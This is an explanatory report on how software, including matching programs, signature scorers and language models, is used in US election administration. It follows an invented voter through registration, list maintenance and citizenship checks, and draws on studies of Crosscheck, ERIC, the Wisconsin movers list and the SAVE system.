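# Risks and safeguards for AI tools used inside election administration

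## Where software enters the running of an election

Election administration is the work of registering voters, keeping the voter roll current, issuing and receiving ballots, counting them and checking the count. In the United States, state and local offices do most of this work, and they have long used software for parts of it. Some programs compare voter records with other government files, others score the signatures on ballot envelopes, and scanners read the marks on paper ballots. Staff in some offices have recently started to draft public messages with language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

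In public debate, people often call all of this software AI. For a voter, the label matters less than how the program reaches its result and whether a person looks at that result before it takes effect.

### One voter's path

Dana Reed, an invented voter, moves to a new state and applies for a driver's license. Her application also serves as an application to register to vote under the National Voter Registration Act of 1993 (NVRA), the main US federal law on removing people from voter rolls. In 2023–2024, motor vehicle offices supplied 37.7% of registration applications in the states the law covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Role in Voter Registration* (2026). Reed must give her license number or, if she has none, the last four digits of her Social Security number if she has one. Software can then compare the number with the records of the agency that issued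 it. An election official approves or rejects the application and must tell Reed the outcome.

Once Reed is on the roll, her entry is subject to list maintenance, the work of keeping the roll current by adding, correcting and removing registrations. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 required states to keep computerized statewide lists, which makes it practical to compare millions of entries at a time. Software checks Reed's entry against sources such as postal change-of-address files and license records. Deciding whether two records describe the same person is called record linkage. If the software finds a suspicious match, it flags her registration as needing attention. Officials decide what happens next. They generally notify the voter and allow a correction before any removal, as the Congressional Research Service's *Voter Registration Records and List Maintenance for Federal Elections*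 explains. Removing many registrations at once, usually from a list that software produced, is called a purge.

Reed votes by mail that autumn. A barcode on her return envelope typically links it to her registration, and a fixed rule stops a second ballot in her name from counting. Many offices then have staff compare the signature on the envelope with those on file by eye. Others use signature-matching software, which scores how closely the signatures match. At least 29 of the largest US counties use such tools, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Electoral Management* (Juneja, 2024), a survey of possible uses published by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democratic institutions. In some offices, the software accepts high-scoring signatures without human review and sends low-scoring ones to staff, who decide whether to reject them. If reviewers reject Reed's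 signature, many states offer her a chance to correct the problem, called a cure, so that her ballot counts.

Staff then separate the ballot from its envelope. After that, nobody can trace it to Reed or remove it from the count. A scanner classifies each voting target as marked or blank, a step called mark interpretation, commonly by measuring how dark the target is and comparing the result with preset limits. A clear mark counts without human review. People examine any ballot the scanner cannot read clearly, which is called adjudication.

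Tabulation is addition, and local officials review and certify the totals. Many states follow with an audit in which people check a sample of the paper ballots against the machine count. One form, the risk-limiting audit, caps the chance that a wrong outcome goes uncorrected. Juneja also uses "audit" for models that search the results for polling places with unusual figures. These models are generally accurate only when levels of fraud are high, and there is little confirmed fraud on which to train or test them. An unusual total may only reflect an unusual neighborhood, but it gives officials a reason to check the ballots.

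### Four kinds of software

Fixed rules are instructions that a person wrote down. A program might flag every pair of registrations with the same license number, or every form without a birth date. Juneja mentions that Indonesian officials use simple pattern matching to find duplicate registrations and filters to find missing data. A badly chosen rule can do a lot of damage, but an outsider who has the rule and the data can rerun it and see exactly why it flagged someone.

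Statistical matching handles records that agree only in part. Two entries may share a surname and birth date but have different first names, and the program estimates the probability that they belong to one person. The best-known American example is the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a consortium of states that compares voter, motor vehicle and other official records. It sends members lists of likely duplicates and of eligible people who have not registered. Juneja describes its software as based on machine learning, so the line between statistical matching and machine learning is not sharp.

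A trained classifier learns to sort cases from examples that people have already labeled. For signature-matching software, developers can supply pairs of signatures, some by the same writer and some not, and the program adjusts itself until its scores separate the two kinds of pairs. Nobody wrote the resulting rule, so it can be hard to tell a voter why her signature scored badly.

Language models produce text in response to written requests. In one case from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI Case Studies* (2026), staff asked a model for a year's calendar of social media posts about election deadlines. They checked the drafts for accuracy, adjusted the tone and added local context. An error they missed could give thousands of people the wrong deadline, though it would not change anyone's registration.

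Whether elections already "use AI" depends largely on which of these kinds one counts as AI. Juneja uses a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that is broad enough to include linear regression, and concludes that AI is not new to elections. *From Promise to Practice*, from the United Nations Development Programme, likewise counts pattern detection and ballot reading among tools that electoral authorities have long used. But *AI and Core Electoral Processes* (P, Simoes and MacCarthaigh, 2023) restricts the term to data-driven methods, leaves out voting machines and rule-based systems, and describes uptake in most countries as very limited or nearly absent.

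Both surveys also mostly describe possible uses. P and colleagues discuss five: maintaining voter lists, choosing polling places, protecting them, authenticating voters and monitoring by video. Juneja covers a longer list, from cost forecasts to voter chatbots, and acknowledges that many are untested. The surveys are therefore good guides to where software might be used, but weak evidence of how well it performs.

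### How many officials use AI

The most recent American figure with a traceable source comes from the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), in which 16% of respondents reported using AI in their work, up from 5% in 2024. The center, a law and policy institute, emailed 8,760 local election officials between January 27 and February 26, 2026, and 834 responded. The 16% figure is weighted by region and size of jurisdiction and has a margin of error of three percentage points. The center's companion article, *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026), reports that the share was double that of 2025.

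The 16% figure refers to officials, not offices, and fewer than one in ten of those invited took part. More importantly, the uses they named most often were drafting social media content and press releases and creating graphics. An official whose county has run signature-matching software for ten years may well not think of it as AI when answering a survey. The figure is therefore best read as a measure of the use of new office tools. It is probably a poor guide to the use of software for record matching or signature checks, which affects much more directly whether a vote counts.

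Demand for rules is growing alongside use of AI. In the same survey, 46% of officials wanted government guidance on AI in election administration, up from 31% in 2024. AI vendors had approached 19% of those surveyed.

These surveys include no comparable figure for other countries. International IDEA's *What Have we Learned About AI in Elections?* draws on workshops in Malaysia, Albania, South Africa, Panama and Senegal, where a third of the participating organizations said they already used AI in election-related work. Fewer than one in five respondents said their organization had an internal human rights or ethics review for new technology. The participants included civil society groups as well as election authorities, and organizations that attend a workshop on AI are not a random sample. Electoral bodies in Senegal and Benin have piloted systems that look for duplicate entries in voter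 lists, and Mexico's electoral institute runs chatbots that help people find their polling station.

### False flags and missed cases

Any program that searches for problems can make two kinds of error. It can wrongly flag an eligible voter, a genuine signature or a valid ballot, or it can miss an ineligible registration, a forged signature or a misread ballot. Many programs give each case a score, and the election office or the vendor sets the threshold at which the software treats a case differently. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

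How many flags are false also depends on the base rate, the share of all records that truly have the problem. The example below uses invented numbers for a roll of 100,000 registrations and a program that flags every entry scoring above the threshold.

| | Threshold 70, base rate 0.1% | Threshold 90, base rate 0.1% | Threshold 70, base rate 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ineligible registrations on the roll | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
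| Ineligible registrations flagged | 90 | 60 | 9,000 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 40 | 1,000 |
| False flags | 999 | 100 | 900 |
| False flags as a share of all flags | 92% | 63% | 9% |

At threshold 70 the program wrongly flags 1% of eligible voters and catches 90% of ineligible registrations, whatever the base rate. Where one registration in ten is bad, its list is mostly right. Where one in a thousand is bad, more than nine flags in ten land on eligible voters, simply because there are so many more of them to be wrong about. Raising the threshold to 90 removes most of the false flags, at the price of 30 more missed cases. (With signatures the scale usually runs the other way: a low score raises the flag, so a higher threshold produces more flags.)

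The table also shows why a single accuracy figure is a poor guide. With the threshold at 70 and a base rate of 0.1%, the program classifies about 99% of records correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would reach 99.9%. Juneja cites an accuracy as low as 74.3% for signature-matching tools, from research published in 2015, and as high as 99.984% for newer methods of reading ballots. Neither number alone is enough to work out how many genuine signatures or valid votes the software would get wrong. A more useful figure comes from research Juneja cites on Crosscheck, a list-matching program formerly used in the United States. The research reported that the program risked removing at least 300 eligible voters to prevent one double vote.

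Voters who are wrongly flagged lose their vote if they cannot clear the flag in time. The notice may go to an address where they no longer collect mail, or they may mistake it for junk. They may lack the document the election office requires, or be traveling when the cure period ends. If they learn of the problem only on Election Day, after the registration deadline, it may be too late to fix.

The harm from a missed case depends on the step. An outdated registration affects the count only if somebody votes under it. A forged signature that passes the check is more serious because it admits an invalid ballot, which officials cannot find again once it has left its envelope. So an office could reasonably tolerate more missed cases in list maintenance than at the signature check, where it also has to consider the genuine ballots that a stricter threshold would hold up.

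P and colleagues expect software to push list maintenance toward removing names, because a program can only examine the records it has, and eligible people who were never added to the roll have no entry there. They suggest building tools that use license or postal records to find these people and invite them to register. ERIC's lists of eligible but unregistered people show that this is workable.

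### Federal limits on removing voters

The NVRA limits what an office may do with a flag. It covers 44 states and the District of Columbia. The other six states are exempt because, when Congress passed the law, they either had no registration requirement or let people register at the polls on Election Day. The law, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 52—Voting and Elections*, requires every program for keeping the roll accurate to be uniform, nondiscriminatory and consistent with the Voting Rights Act. This rule applies to matching software as well as to clerks' procedures. The law also bars states from removing people merely for failing to vote.

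If the office suspects that Reed has moved but she has not confirmed in writing that she has left the jurisdiction, it must send her a forwardable notice with a prepaid return card. It may remove her only if she fails to respond and then does not vote in any election through the second federal general election after the notice. If the card went out in March 2027, Reed would stay on the roll until after the general election of November 2030. Even if the records wrongly show that she has moved, she can vote at her polling place by affirming that she still lives at the old address.

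States exempt from this wait can give voters much less time to respond. Wisconsin, one of them, has sent postcards to people who may have moved, according to administrative records. A sample card reproduced by P and colleagues gives recipients 30 days to act if they want to stay registered.

States must also complete any program to "systematically remove the names of ineligible voters" at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. During those 90 days, they may still correct records and remove people who ask to leave the roll, people who have died, and people disqualified under state law by a criminal conviction or mental incapacity. The deadline is meant to give wrongly removed voters enough time to fix the mistake (Lo, 2026, *A federal law bans late voter roll purges*).

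The law gives outsiders some ways to check compliance. States must keep list-maintenance records for at least two years and open them to the public. These records include the names of everyone who received a mover's notice and whether each person responded. An injured voter can sue after giving the state written notice and up to 90 days to correct the violation. If the violation occurred in the last 30 days before a federal election, the voter can sue without giving notice first.

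The reach of the 90-day rule is now in dispute. On the day the period began in 2024, Virginia's governor ordered daily updates to remove people who had not verified their citizenship to the motor vehicle department. Federal judges found that the program probably broke the rule, and it did remove eligible voters, but the Supreme Court, without giving reasons, let it continue. Arizona law requires officials to look for noncitizens in available databases and cancel their registrations. A federal appeals court held that this program is systematic and cannot run within the 90 days, and that ruling remains in effect for now, the ABA Journal reported.

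The Republican National Committee (2026) asked the Supreme Court to reverse that ruling, and the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Respondent* (2026) supported the request. The Court accepted *Republican National Committee v. Mi Familia Vota* (2026) on June 29. *Supreme Court to hear fight over Arizona voting laws* (CBS News, 2026) reports that argument is set for December 8. Lo does not expect a decision before 2027.

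Republican officials in Arizona and Ohio argue that the 90-day rule's ban on removing "ineligible voters" does not cover noncitizens, and that their own removals are individual decisions rather than systematic ones. The second argument matters well beyond citizenship, because officials end up opening individual files for nearly every list that software produces. If that step were enough to make a removal individual, the rule would restrain very few purges. The argument about noncitizens is narrower, but it would let states act on flags from federal citizenship checks right up to Election Day, when a citizen flagged by mistake has the least time to respond.

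## How voter records are matched, and how matches go wrong

Officials usually start a list of voters to remove by matching records between two files, such as a voter roll and a state's license records. No single number identifies every American voter in all such files, so the program has to infer which records belong to the same person from names, birth dates, addresses and whatever parts of official numbers the files contain.

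### From two files to a list of flags

Before matching, staff or software clean both files. They put entries into a common form, so that "Street" and "St." do not count as a difference, and look for placeholders that resemble real data. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) reports that 14% of the records in a national file of votes cast in 2012 had a birthday on the first of a month, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Some offices enter that date when they do not know the real one, which makes two people with the same placeholder look more alike than they are.

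Next the program chooses which pairs to compare. Two states with five million registrations each produce 25 trillion possible pairs, far too many to examine. Programs therefore sort records into blocks, perhaps by birth year and first letter of surname, and compare only records in the same block. They miss a true match when its two records fall in different blocks, as Binette and Steorts (2022) explain in *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a review of the field. If a clerk typed a birth year of 1958 instead of 1985 on one record, for example, the program never compares it with the other.

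The program then compares each remaining pair field by field. It can require identical entries or measure how much the entries differ. One common measure, the edit distance, counts the letters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into the other, so "Jon" is one edit from "John".

Finally, the program combines the comparisons into a decision or a score, and a threshold separates matches from the rest. Some systems set aside uncertain cases for people to review. The Arizona Department of Health Services' *IWeb Administrator Guide*, written for the state's immunization records, describes three outcomes: match, non-match and possible match. An election clerk reviewing a possible match might compare old addresses or signatures. For many records flagged during list maintenance, though, the main check is a postcard sent to the voter.

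### Exact rules, scores and learned matchers

Exact matching links two records only if the chosen fields are identical. Binette and Steorts report that fixed rules of this general kind are the most common method in practice. Such rules give no measure of confidence, and they can miss a true match because of a typing error or wrongly link two people who share a name and birthday.

Whether a false match or a missed match hurts voters depends on how the office uses the result. In a search for duplicates, a false match flags an eligible voter as a possible duplicate. Georgia's "exact match" law required a registration to agree exactly with driver or Social Security records, so a missed match caused by a variant spelling could put an eligible person's registration on hold.

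The standard alternative is a score that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. It uses two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to one person. It is below 1 because people move, marry and make typing errors. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. The score is:

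log₂(λ / (1 − λ)) + the sum of log₂(*m* / *u*) over agreeing fields + the sum of log₂((1 − *m*) / (1 − *u*)) over disagreeing fields

Here λ is the probability that two records drawn at random belong to the same person. Each additional point doubles the odds of a match, and a missing field usually adds nothing.

Dana Reed, the invented voter who moved to a new state, is registered as Dana M. Reed in her old state, but a clerk in the new state typed Dana N. Reed. If each state has five million registrations and 50,000 people are on both rolls, λ is two in a billion, and the pair formed by her two records starts 28.9 points below even odds. The values of *m* and *u* below are also invented.

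| Field | Result | *m* | *u* | Points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting odds | | | | −28.9 |
| Surname | Agrees | 0.90 | 0.001 | +9.8 |
| First name | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.002 | +8.9 |
| Birth date | Agrees | 0.97 | 1/21,900 | +14.4 |
| Middle initial | Disagrees | 0.90 | 0.08 | −3.2 |
| Total | | | | +1.0 |

A total of 1 means odds of two to one, or a probability of about 67%. That justifies a closer look but is a poor reason to cancel a registration. Suppose both files also contain the last four digits of a Social Security number, with *m* at 0.98 and *u* at one in 10,000. If the digits agree, the pair gains 13.3 points and the probability rises above 99.99%. If they differ, it loses 5.6 points and the probability falls to about 4%. One good identifier can outweigh most of the other evidence, provided both offices have it.

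Splink, a free program described in Real World Data Science (2023), can estimate *m* and *u* from the files themselves, without labeled examples. It starts with rough values, scores the pairs, uses the scores to revise the values, and repeats until the values barely change.

The method assumes that the fields are independent of one another, an assumption that MoJ Analytical Services, a team in Britain's justice ministry, lists as central to the model. But names and birth dates are related, because first names go in and out of fashion and people who share one tend to be close in age. Goel and colleagues also found that women named June were often born in June. Chance agreement on both fields is therefore more common than the formula implies, and the score comes out too high.

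A basic version also gives every surname the same *u*. If Reed's first name and surname were each ten times as common as the table assumes, the correct total would be 6.6 points lower and the probability would be about 2%. Some programs adjust for the frequency of each name, which matters a great deal for voters with common names.

Learned matchers are classifiers that replace the formula with a rule derived from labeled pairs of records. The rule can pick up combinations, such as that a shared name and address with birth dates 25 years apart usually means a parent and child. But someone has to label the pairs, and a rule trained on one state's records may do worse where naming customs or record-keeping differ. The formula is also easier to explain and dispute, since an official could show Reed the table above line by line and she could challenge any of it.

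### Why a shared name and birth date prove little

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two states have the same first name and surname, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 21,900 days, or 60 years. There are 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million possible cross-state pairs. Each pair has a one in 21,900 chance of sharing a birth date, so about 46 pairs match by chance. If 20 of these people are on both states' rolls, a search by name and birth date returns about 66 pairs, and seven in ten are wrong.

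Goel and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate how many people voted twice in 2012. They grouped vote records by first name, surname and birth year, and counted the pairs within each group that shared a birthday. They then subtracted the pairs that chance alone would produce:

double votes ≈ (*M* − *S* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2) / (1 − *S*)

*M* is the number of matching pairs in the group, *n* is the number of vote records, and *S* is the probability that two different people in the group share a birthday. *S* would be 1/365 if birthdays were evenly spread, but it was estimated from the actual pattern of births, including the seasonal popularity of names.

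Excluding placeholder birthdays and seven states with doubtful records left 104 million votes and 763,133 matching pairs. About 21,700 of these pairs, or 3%, looked like one person voting twice. That scales up to roughly 33,000 people nationwide, or one voter in 4,000.

The estimate that one in 4,000 voters voted twice may still be too high, because clerks sometimes record a vote against the wrong name. The study compared paper poll books with electronic records in 47 Philadelphia precincts. About 1% of registrations with no vote in the poll book had one in the electronic file. If that rate held nationally, the estimate would fall to about one in 13,000, and an error rate of 1.3% would account for nearly all the apparent double votes. Philadelphia may not be typical, so it is safest to treat one in 4,000 as an upper estimate.

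### Crosscheck and the older registration

The Interstate Crosscheck Program relied on this kind of match. Kansas led it from 2005, and it grew from four states to nearly 30, according to a history of interstate matching by the MIT Election Lab. The program applied fixed rules. In its early form, staff wrote database queries that looked for identical names and birth dates, without machine learning. In 2013 it announced 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states.

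Goel and colleagues asked every participating state for its 2012 list, but only Iowa could supply a usable one. Iowa's list contained 100,140 pairs of registrations with the same first name, surname and birth date. In 65% of the pairs, at least one state lacked the last four Social Security digits, so officials often had no good way to tell a true match from a false one. Where both states had the digits, the digits matched in 25,987 pairs, about three-quarters. These pairs were almost certainly people registered twice, and the researchers looked up which of the two registrations had been used.

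| Registration used to vote in 2012 | Pairs with the same last four digits |
|---|---:|
| Both | 7 |
| Only the older one | 2,542 |
| Only the newer one, or date unknown | 9,430 |
| Neither | 14,008 |

Crosscheck advised states to cancel the older registration when the digits matched and the middle names were consistent. Among these pairs, following that advice would have stopped seven double votes but canceled 2,542 registrations used to cast a single, apparently legitimate vote. That ratio, 363 to one, is the source of the often-quoted figure of 300. The 2014 list gives 224 to one. Both ratios rest on a handful of double votes in one state's data, but even if there had been 70 double votes instead of seven, the rule would have canceled about 36 legitimate registrations for each one.

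The older registration can be the current one because some states record the date when a voter first registered, while others record the date of the latest change. A person may also move away, register elsewhere and come back. Indiana nevertheless wrote a similar rule into law, without requiring the Social Security digits to match, and a federal appeals court blocked removals under that law in 2019. Crosscheck ended that year, when Kansas suspended it after a lawsuit over poor security that had exposed the details of 945 voters.

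Matches can go wrong even when states compare full Social Security numbers. In 2006 Kentucky used them to compare its roll with those of South Carolina and Tennessee, and removed 8,105 people who seemed to have registered more recently in the other states. A month later, 259 of them came to vote in a primary. The MIT Election Lab gives the error rate as 10%, though 259 is about 3% of those removed. The true rate could be higher than 3%, since the count includes only people who tried to vote. A court ordered Kentucky to restore everyone it had removed.

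Oregon and Washington were more careful in 2008. They found 8,292 matches among 5.5 million records, and more than half of these appeared only after they relaxed the rule to compare middle initials instead of full middle names. They wrote to 1,312 voters in border counties and canceled 731 registrations based on the replies. They left a voter's registration unchanged if the voter did not reply.

### How ERIC matches records

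The Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a consortium of states, gives its matching software much more data. At least every 60 days, members send it their voter and motor vehicle records, which include addresses, license numbers and the last four Social Security digits where available. ERIC adds federal death records and postal change-of-address data.

Before a state sends its files, it converts license numbers, Social Security digits and birth dates into scrambled strings called hashes. Identical entries produce identical hashes, so the software can compare them without anyone at ERIC reading the originals. This protects privacy but makes some matches harder to find, because a birth date with one wrong digit generally produces a completely different hash.

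ERIC licenses its matching software from IBM, and a company called Senzing developed it. The software groups records that seem to belong to one person and compares each new record with the whole group. For example, two voter registrations may have too little in common to link until a driver's license record supplies a mailing address that connects them. The software can also use birth dates to tell apart two voters who share a name and address, such as a father and son.

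ERIC uses these groups to produce lists of people who seem to have moved, died or registered twice. Its members decide whom to contact and whom to remove.

### The Wisconsin movers list

ERIC's error rate is hard for outsiders to measure because members are not allowed to disclose its lists, partly to comply with a federal law on the privacy of driver records. Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021) were able to estimate it in Wisconsin, where poll books are public, in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*.

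In October 2017 ERIC gave Wisconsin's election commission the names of 341,855 registered voters who might have moved. The commission mailed each a postcard, and 6,153 people replied that they were still eligible at the same address. It then took the other 335,702 off the roll at once, since Wisconsin is exempt from the federal waiting period. After some of these people turned up to vote in February 2018, the commission restored 12,133 registrations whose data was doubtful. It listed most of the others in separate poll books for that year's three remaining statewide elections. Anyone in these books who had not moved could sign and vote.

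The researchers collected the books from a random sample of precincts, 60,145 names in all, and traced the registrations in statewide files from before and after the elections. They estimate that at least 4% of the people listed voted at the address that the data had marked as out of date. The true share could be higher because the estimate misses people who had not moved but did not vote. Among listed people who voted in Wisconsin, the share was about 9%, which the researchers consider a likely maximum because voters who have moved are harder to trace.

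Neither figure includes people whom the commission had already cleared. Adding the postcard replies, the restored registrations and the roughly 9,000 people who voted from the special books gives about 27,000 apparent false flags, or 8% of the original list. The postcard, the safeguard meant to catch them, identified only 6,153.

The errors affected minority registrants at a higher rate. An estimated 6.5% of minority registrants in the books voted at the flagged address, compared with 2.7% of white registrants. These figures are based on each person's estimated probability of belonging to a racial group. Differences in turnout do not explain the gap. Among people who voted under their original registration, about 21% of Black voters and 10% of white voters did so at the flagged address. Comparing people within the same municipality narrows the gap by about a third.

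The data did not support Huber and colleagues' expectation that apartment buildings and large households, whose addresses are harder to match, would account for much of the difference. They suspect that frequent moves are the cause, because moves make it harder to tell which address is current, but they had no moving histories to test this. They do not suggest that anyone targeted minority voters. A process can produce a large racial difference without anyone intending it, and this one was measured only because Wisconsin printed the extra poll books.

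### Whether AI produced the list

Huber and colleagues describe a Wisconsin process that compared voter records with license, postal and other states' voter records. A postcard followed, and officials then decided to remove people who did not answer. Brookings' *8 best practices for state election officials on AI* (2024) cites the Wisconsin result as an error of "AI list maintenance", which does not match this description.

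"Statistical matching" describes ERIC's software more accurately than "artificial intelligence", though the AI label has some basis. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Another use for A.I.* describes the software as artificial intelligence, Juneja classes it as machine learning, and ERIC itself refers to "entity-centric learning". But ERIC explains that phrase as matching that improves when more records about a person arrive, and does not mention training on labeled examples.

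The label also draws attention away from what went wrong. The commission traced false flags to different spellings of street names, post office boxes, and vehicles registered at a business, a vacation home or a child's college address. In the vehicle cases, the software may have identified the right person. The mistake was to treat a newer address in a license file as proof of a move. A better matching program would not prevent that mistake, but a second letter might correct it.

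There is no public record of an election office using a learned matcher (a program trained on labeled pairs of records) to remove voters. ERIC's software is the nearest known candidate. P and colleagues found little evidence in 2023 of any AI in list maintenance, but this is only mildly reassuring because states and vendors publish so little about their methods.

### What stale rolls cost and what matching finds

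Huber and colleagues consider list maintenance essential and do not conclude that states should stop using ERIC. They note that a large majority of the people ERIC flagged had moved. About one American in ten moves each year, and few tell the election office. A 2012 Pew study that ERIC cites found that about one registration in eight was invalid or seriously inaccurate. It also found more than 1.8 million dead people on the rolls and about 2.75 million people with registrations in more than one state.

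Very little of this is fraud, but it causes problems. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC)* (2014) mentions returned mail and provisional ballots, which officials must set aside and check individually. Duplicate registrations can also affect where people vote. Dahl, Engelberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-State Strategic Voting*, estimate that 3% of American voters are registered in two states, and find that these voters are more likely to vote in whichever state is a swing state or mails every voter a ballot.

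Outdated voter registrations can create false evidence of fraud. Goel and colleagues describe a television station's report that a North Carolina legislator had voted in two states in 2004. His mother had actually signed the South Carolina poll book beside his old registration instead of her own.

Matching finds a great many outdated records. Figures from ERIC (2025) cover its reports to members from 2013 through September 2025.

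| Type of report | Records |
|---|---:|
| Moved within a state, or needs an update | 29.6 million |
| Moved to another state | 13.8 million |
| Duplicate within a state | 1.4 million |
| Deceased | 0.7 million |

An unknown share of these flags are false. From 2012 through 2025, ERIC also sent members about 63 million records of people who seemed eligible but were not registered. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) argues that well-designed list maintenance can serve both access and integrity. This is plausible because ERIC sends both kinds of list, and because Oregon and Washington left people on the roll when they did not reply.

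### The states that left ERIC

ERIC can detect a voter's move between two states only if both are members. Membership peaked in 2022 at 33 states and the District of Columbia, and then nine states left. According to the Movement Advancement Project (2026), Louisiana withdrew in January 2022, and Alabama, Florida, Missouri, Ohio, West Virginia, Virginia, Iowa and Texas withdrew in 2023. Virginia has since rejoined, and ERIC now lists 27 states and the District of Columbia as members.

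The withdrawals followed false claims that ERIC was a partisan project, but also a real disagreement about its purpose. Alabama's secretary of state, Wes Allen, objected that members had to contact unregistered people to encourage them to register. ERIC's lists of these people contain no party information. In July 2025 the members voted unanimously to let each state choose which reports to request, though a state must still act on any report it receives.

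The main replacement is the Alabama Voter Integrity Database (AVID), which covered 11 states by September 2026. Despite its name, it is largely a series of agreements between Alabama and individual states. Democracy Docket's *Red States Struggle to Build New Systems to Share Voter Data*, from a news site founded by a Democratic election lawyer, reports that the agreements do not cover Social Security or license numbers and require no audits. The site also cites Alabama's count of more than a million voters flagged and nearly half a million removed. Matching between states seems to account for only a small part of this. Yellowhammer News' *Texas joins Alabama's voter integrity database to expand cross-state election security* quotes Allen as saying that such matching had started the removal of nearly 40,000 voters.

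Without the stronger identifiers, AVID faces the same problem of chance matches as Crosscheck. *The Challenges of Voter List Maintenance After a State Leaves ERIC* (Manion and Kimball, 2026) draws the same comparison. Nobody outside AVID has measured its error rate. Georgia, Kentucky and Virginia belong to both AVID and ERIC, so they could usefully test AVID by running the same records through each system.

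Manion and Kimball also interviewed 17 election officials in six states. The local officials all said nobody had consulted them before their state left ERIC. They disagreed about whether their rolls had become less accurate, but consistently said keeping the rolls accurate now took more work, especially identifying voters who had moved to another state. All who gave an opinion wanted to rejoin. The interviews are preliminary and the sample is small.

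ERIC now faces pressure from the federal government as well. In September 2026 the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, wrote to the Justice Department alleging that ERIC exposes private data and obstructs efforts to prevent noncitizens from voting. Georgia's election board then asked the department to investigate, as Rice (2026) reports in *Georgia's GOP-controlled election board wants DOJ to investigate nonpartisan voter roll maintenance program*. ERIC denies using data for partisan purposes and says a federal court this year found similar allegations frivolous and sanctioned the lawyers who made them.

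ERIC is of little use for checking whether a registered voter is a citizen. Its members leave out the records of identifiable noncitizens before they submit license data, so its reports cover moves, deaths and duplicates.

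## Checking voters' citizenship against federal data

People who register to vote in the United States swear that they are citizens, and most states do not ask for documents to prove it. Election offices can check citizenship through Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a search service run by US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Since 2025, states have used SAVE to check tens of millions of registrations.

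SAVE uses data matching, not machine learning. It looks up a person's records in government databases and reports the citizenship status it finds. Its lessons also apply to machine learning because most of its known errors came from out-of-date records, and most of the harm came from how officials used the results. A trained classifier that relied on the same records would be prone to the same errors, and officials could act on its flags just as hastily.

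### From single checks to whole voter rolls

The government created SAVE in 1987 so that agencies paying benefits could confirm applicants' immigration status. *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026) reports that election offices could also use it but rarely did. USCIS charged for each search, and staff had to enter people one at a time, each with an immigration number issued by DHS, which voter registration forms do not ask for. SAVE had no access to Social Security records, so it returned nothing on citizens born in the United States.

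A 2018 report by the US Commission on Civil Rights, quoted by the Brennan Center, found that SAVE did not include all naturalized citizens or all citizens born abroad to American parents.

States' own attempts to find noncitizens had gone badly. Texas abandoned a search in 2019 after it wrongly flagged thousands of citizens as noncitizens. In August 2024, Alabama's secretary of state removed more than 3,000 supposed noncitizens from the roll. OPB (2025) reported that a judge stopped the program when thousands of them turned out to be citizens. Many election officials therefore welcomed the prospect of better federal data.

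On March 25, 2025, President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to federal citizenship data, as Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?* recounts. The order set off a rush to rebuild SAVE within 30 days, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. A senior USCIS official later said on a recorded call that the agency had tested the new version and released it to users in two weeks.

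USCIS dropped the fees and let offices upload thousands of records at once. It also connected SAVE to Social Security data, so a state could search with a full Social Security number or just the last four digits. Later it added passport records.

DHS published the legally required notice of the changes, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records*, on October 31, 2025, after Texas had searched its whole voter roll and announced the results. Blair and van Dijk (2025), writing for the Texas Civil Rights Project, urged the department to reconsider the expansion.

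By October 2026, Friedman and Orey counted 101 election offices in 29 states with agreements to use SAVE. The government told the Supreme Court that since May 2025 the new version had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635, or about one in 2,300, as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

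### How SAVE misreads naturalized citizens

Suppose Dana Reed, the invented voter, was born in Canada. She moved to the United States as a permanent resident, got a Social Security number to work, and became a citizen ten years later. Her state now uploads its voter roll, including her name, birth date and the last four digits of her Social Security number.

SAVE checks Social Security data first. Reed's Social Security file dates from before her naturalization, so it still lists her as a noncitizen unless someone has updated it. If it had listed her as a citizen, the search could have ended there.

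DHS then searches other databases. Its own immigration records are the best evidence of Reed's naturalization, but SAVE needs her DHS number to search them and cannot always find that number. A USCIS employee explained this gap to Missouri officials in emails that ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained. If Reed has an American passport, the passport records may confirm her citizenship. If she does not, or if her state ran its search before USCIS added those records, SAVE flags her as a potential noncitizen.

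The errors fall mainly on naturalized citizens, because most people born in the United States were already citizens when they got their Social Security numbers. In a lawsuit before the overhaul, the Fair Elections Center's *Voting Rights Project* obtained a letter in which the Social Security Administration confirmed that its data are not reliable for checking citizenship.

Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, has acknowledged that SAVE cannot always find the latest information on people born abroad. He said it either confirms citizenship or fails to confirm it, in which case the state has to find out more. By his account, a flag can simply mean that SAVE did not find the right record, so it is much weaker evidence than a document showing that someone is not a citizen.

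### Texas: notices first, records later

By September 2025, Texas had uploaded its entire roll of more than 18 million voters to SAVE. In late October, during early voting in state and local elections, Secretary of State Jane Nelson announced that SAVE had identified 2,724 potential noncitizens.

Nelson's office sent the names to the counties without checking them. A spokesperson later said that the office was not an investigative agency. Counties mailed notices asking for proof of citizenship and canceled the registrations of people who did not respond within 30 days, according to Votebeat, a news organization that covers election administration. Practice varied because many clerks were unsure what the state wanted. Some waited for instructions, and others mailed notices but chose not to cancel the registrations of people who did not reply.

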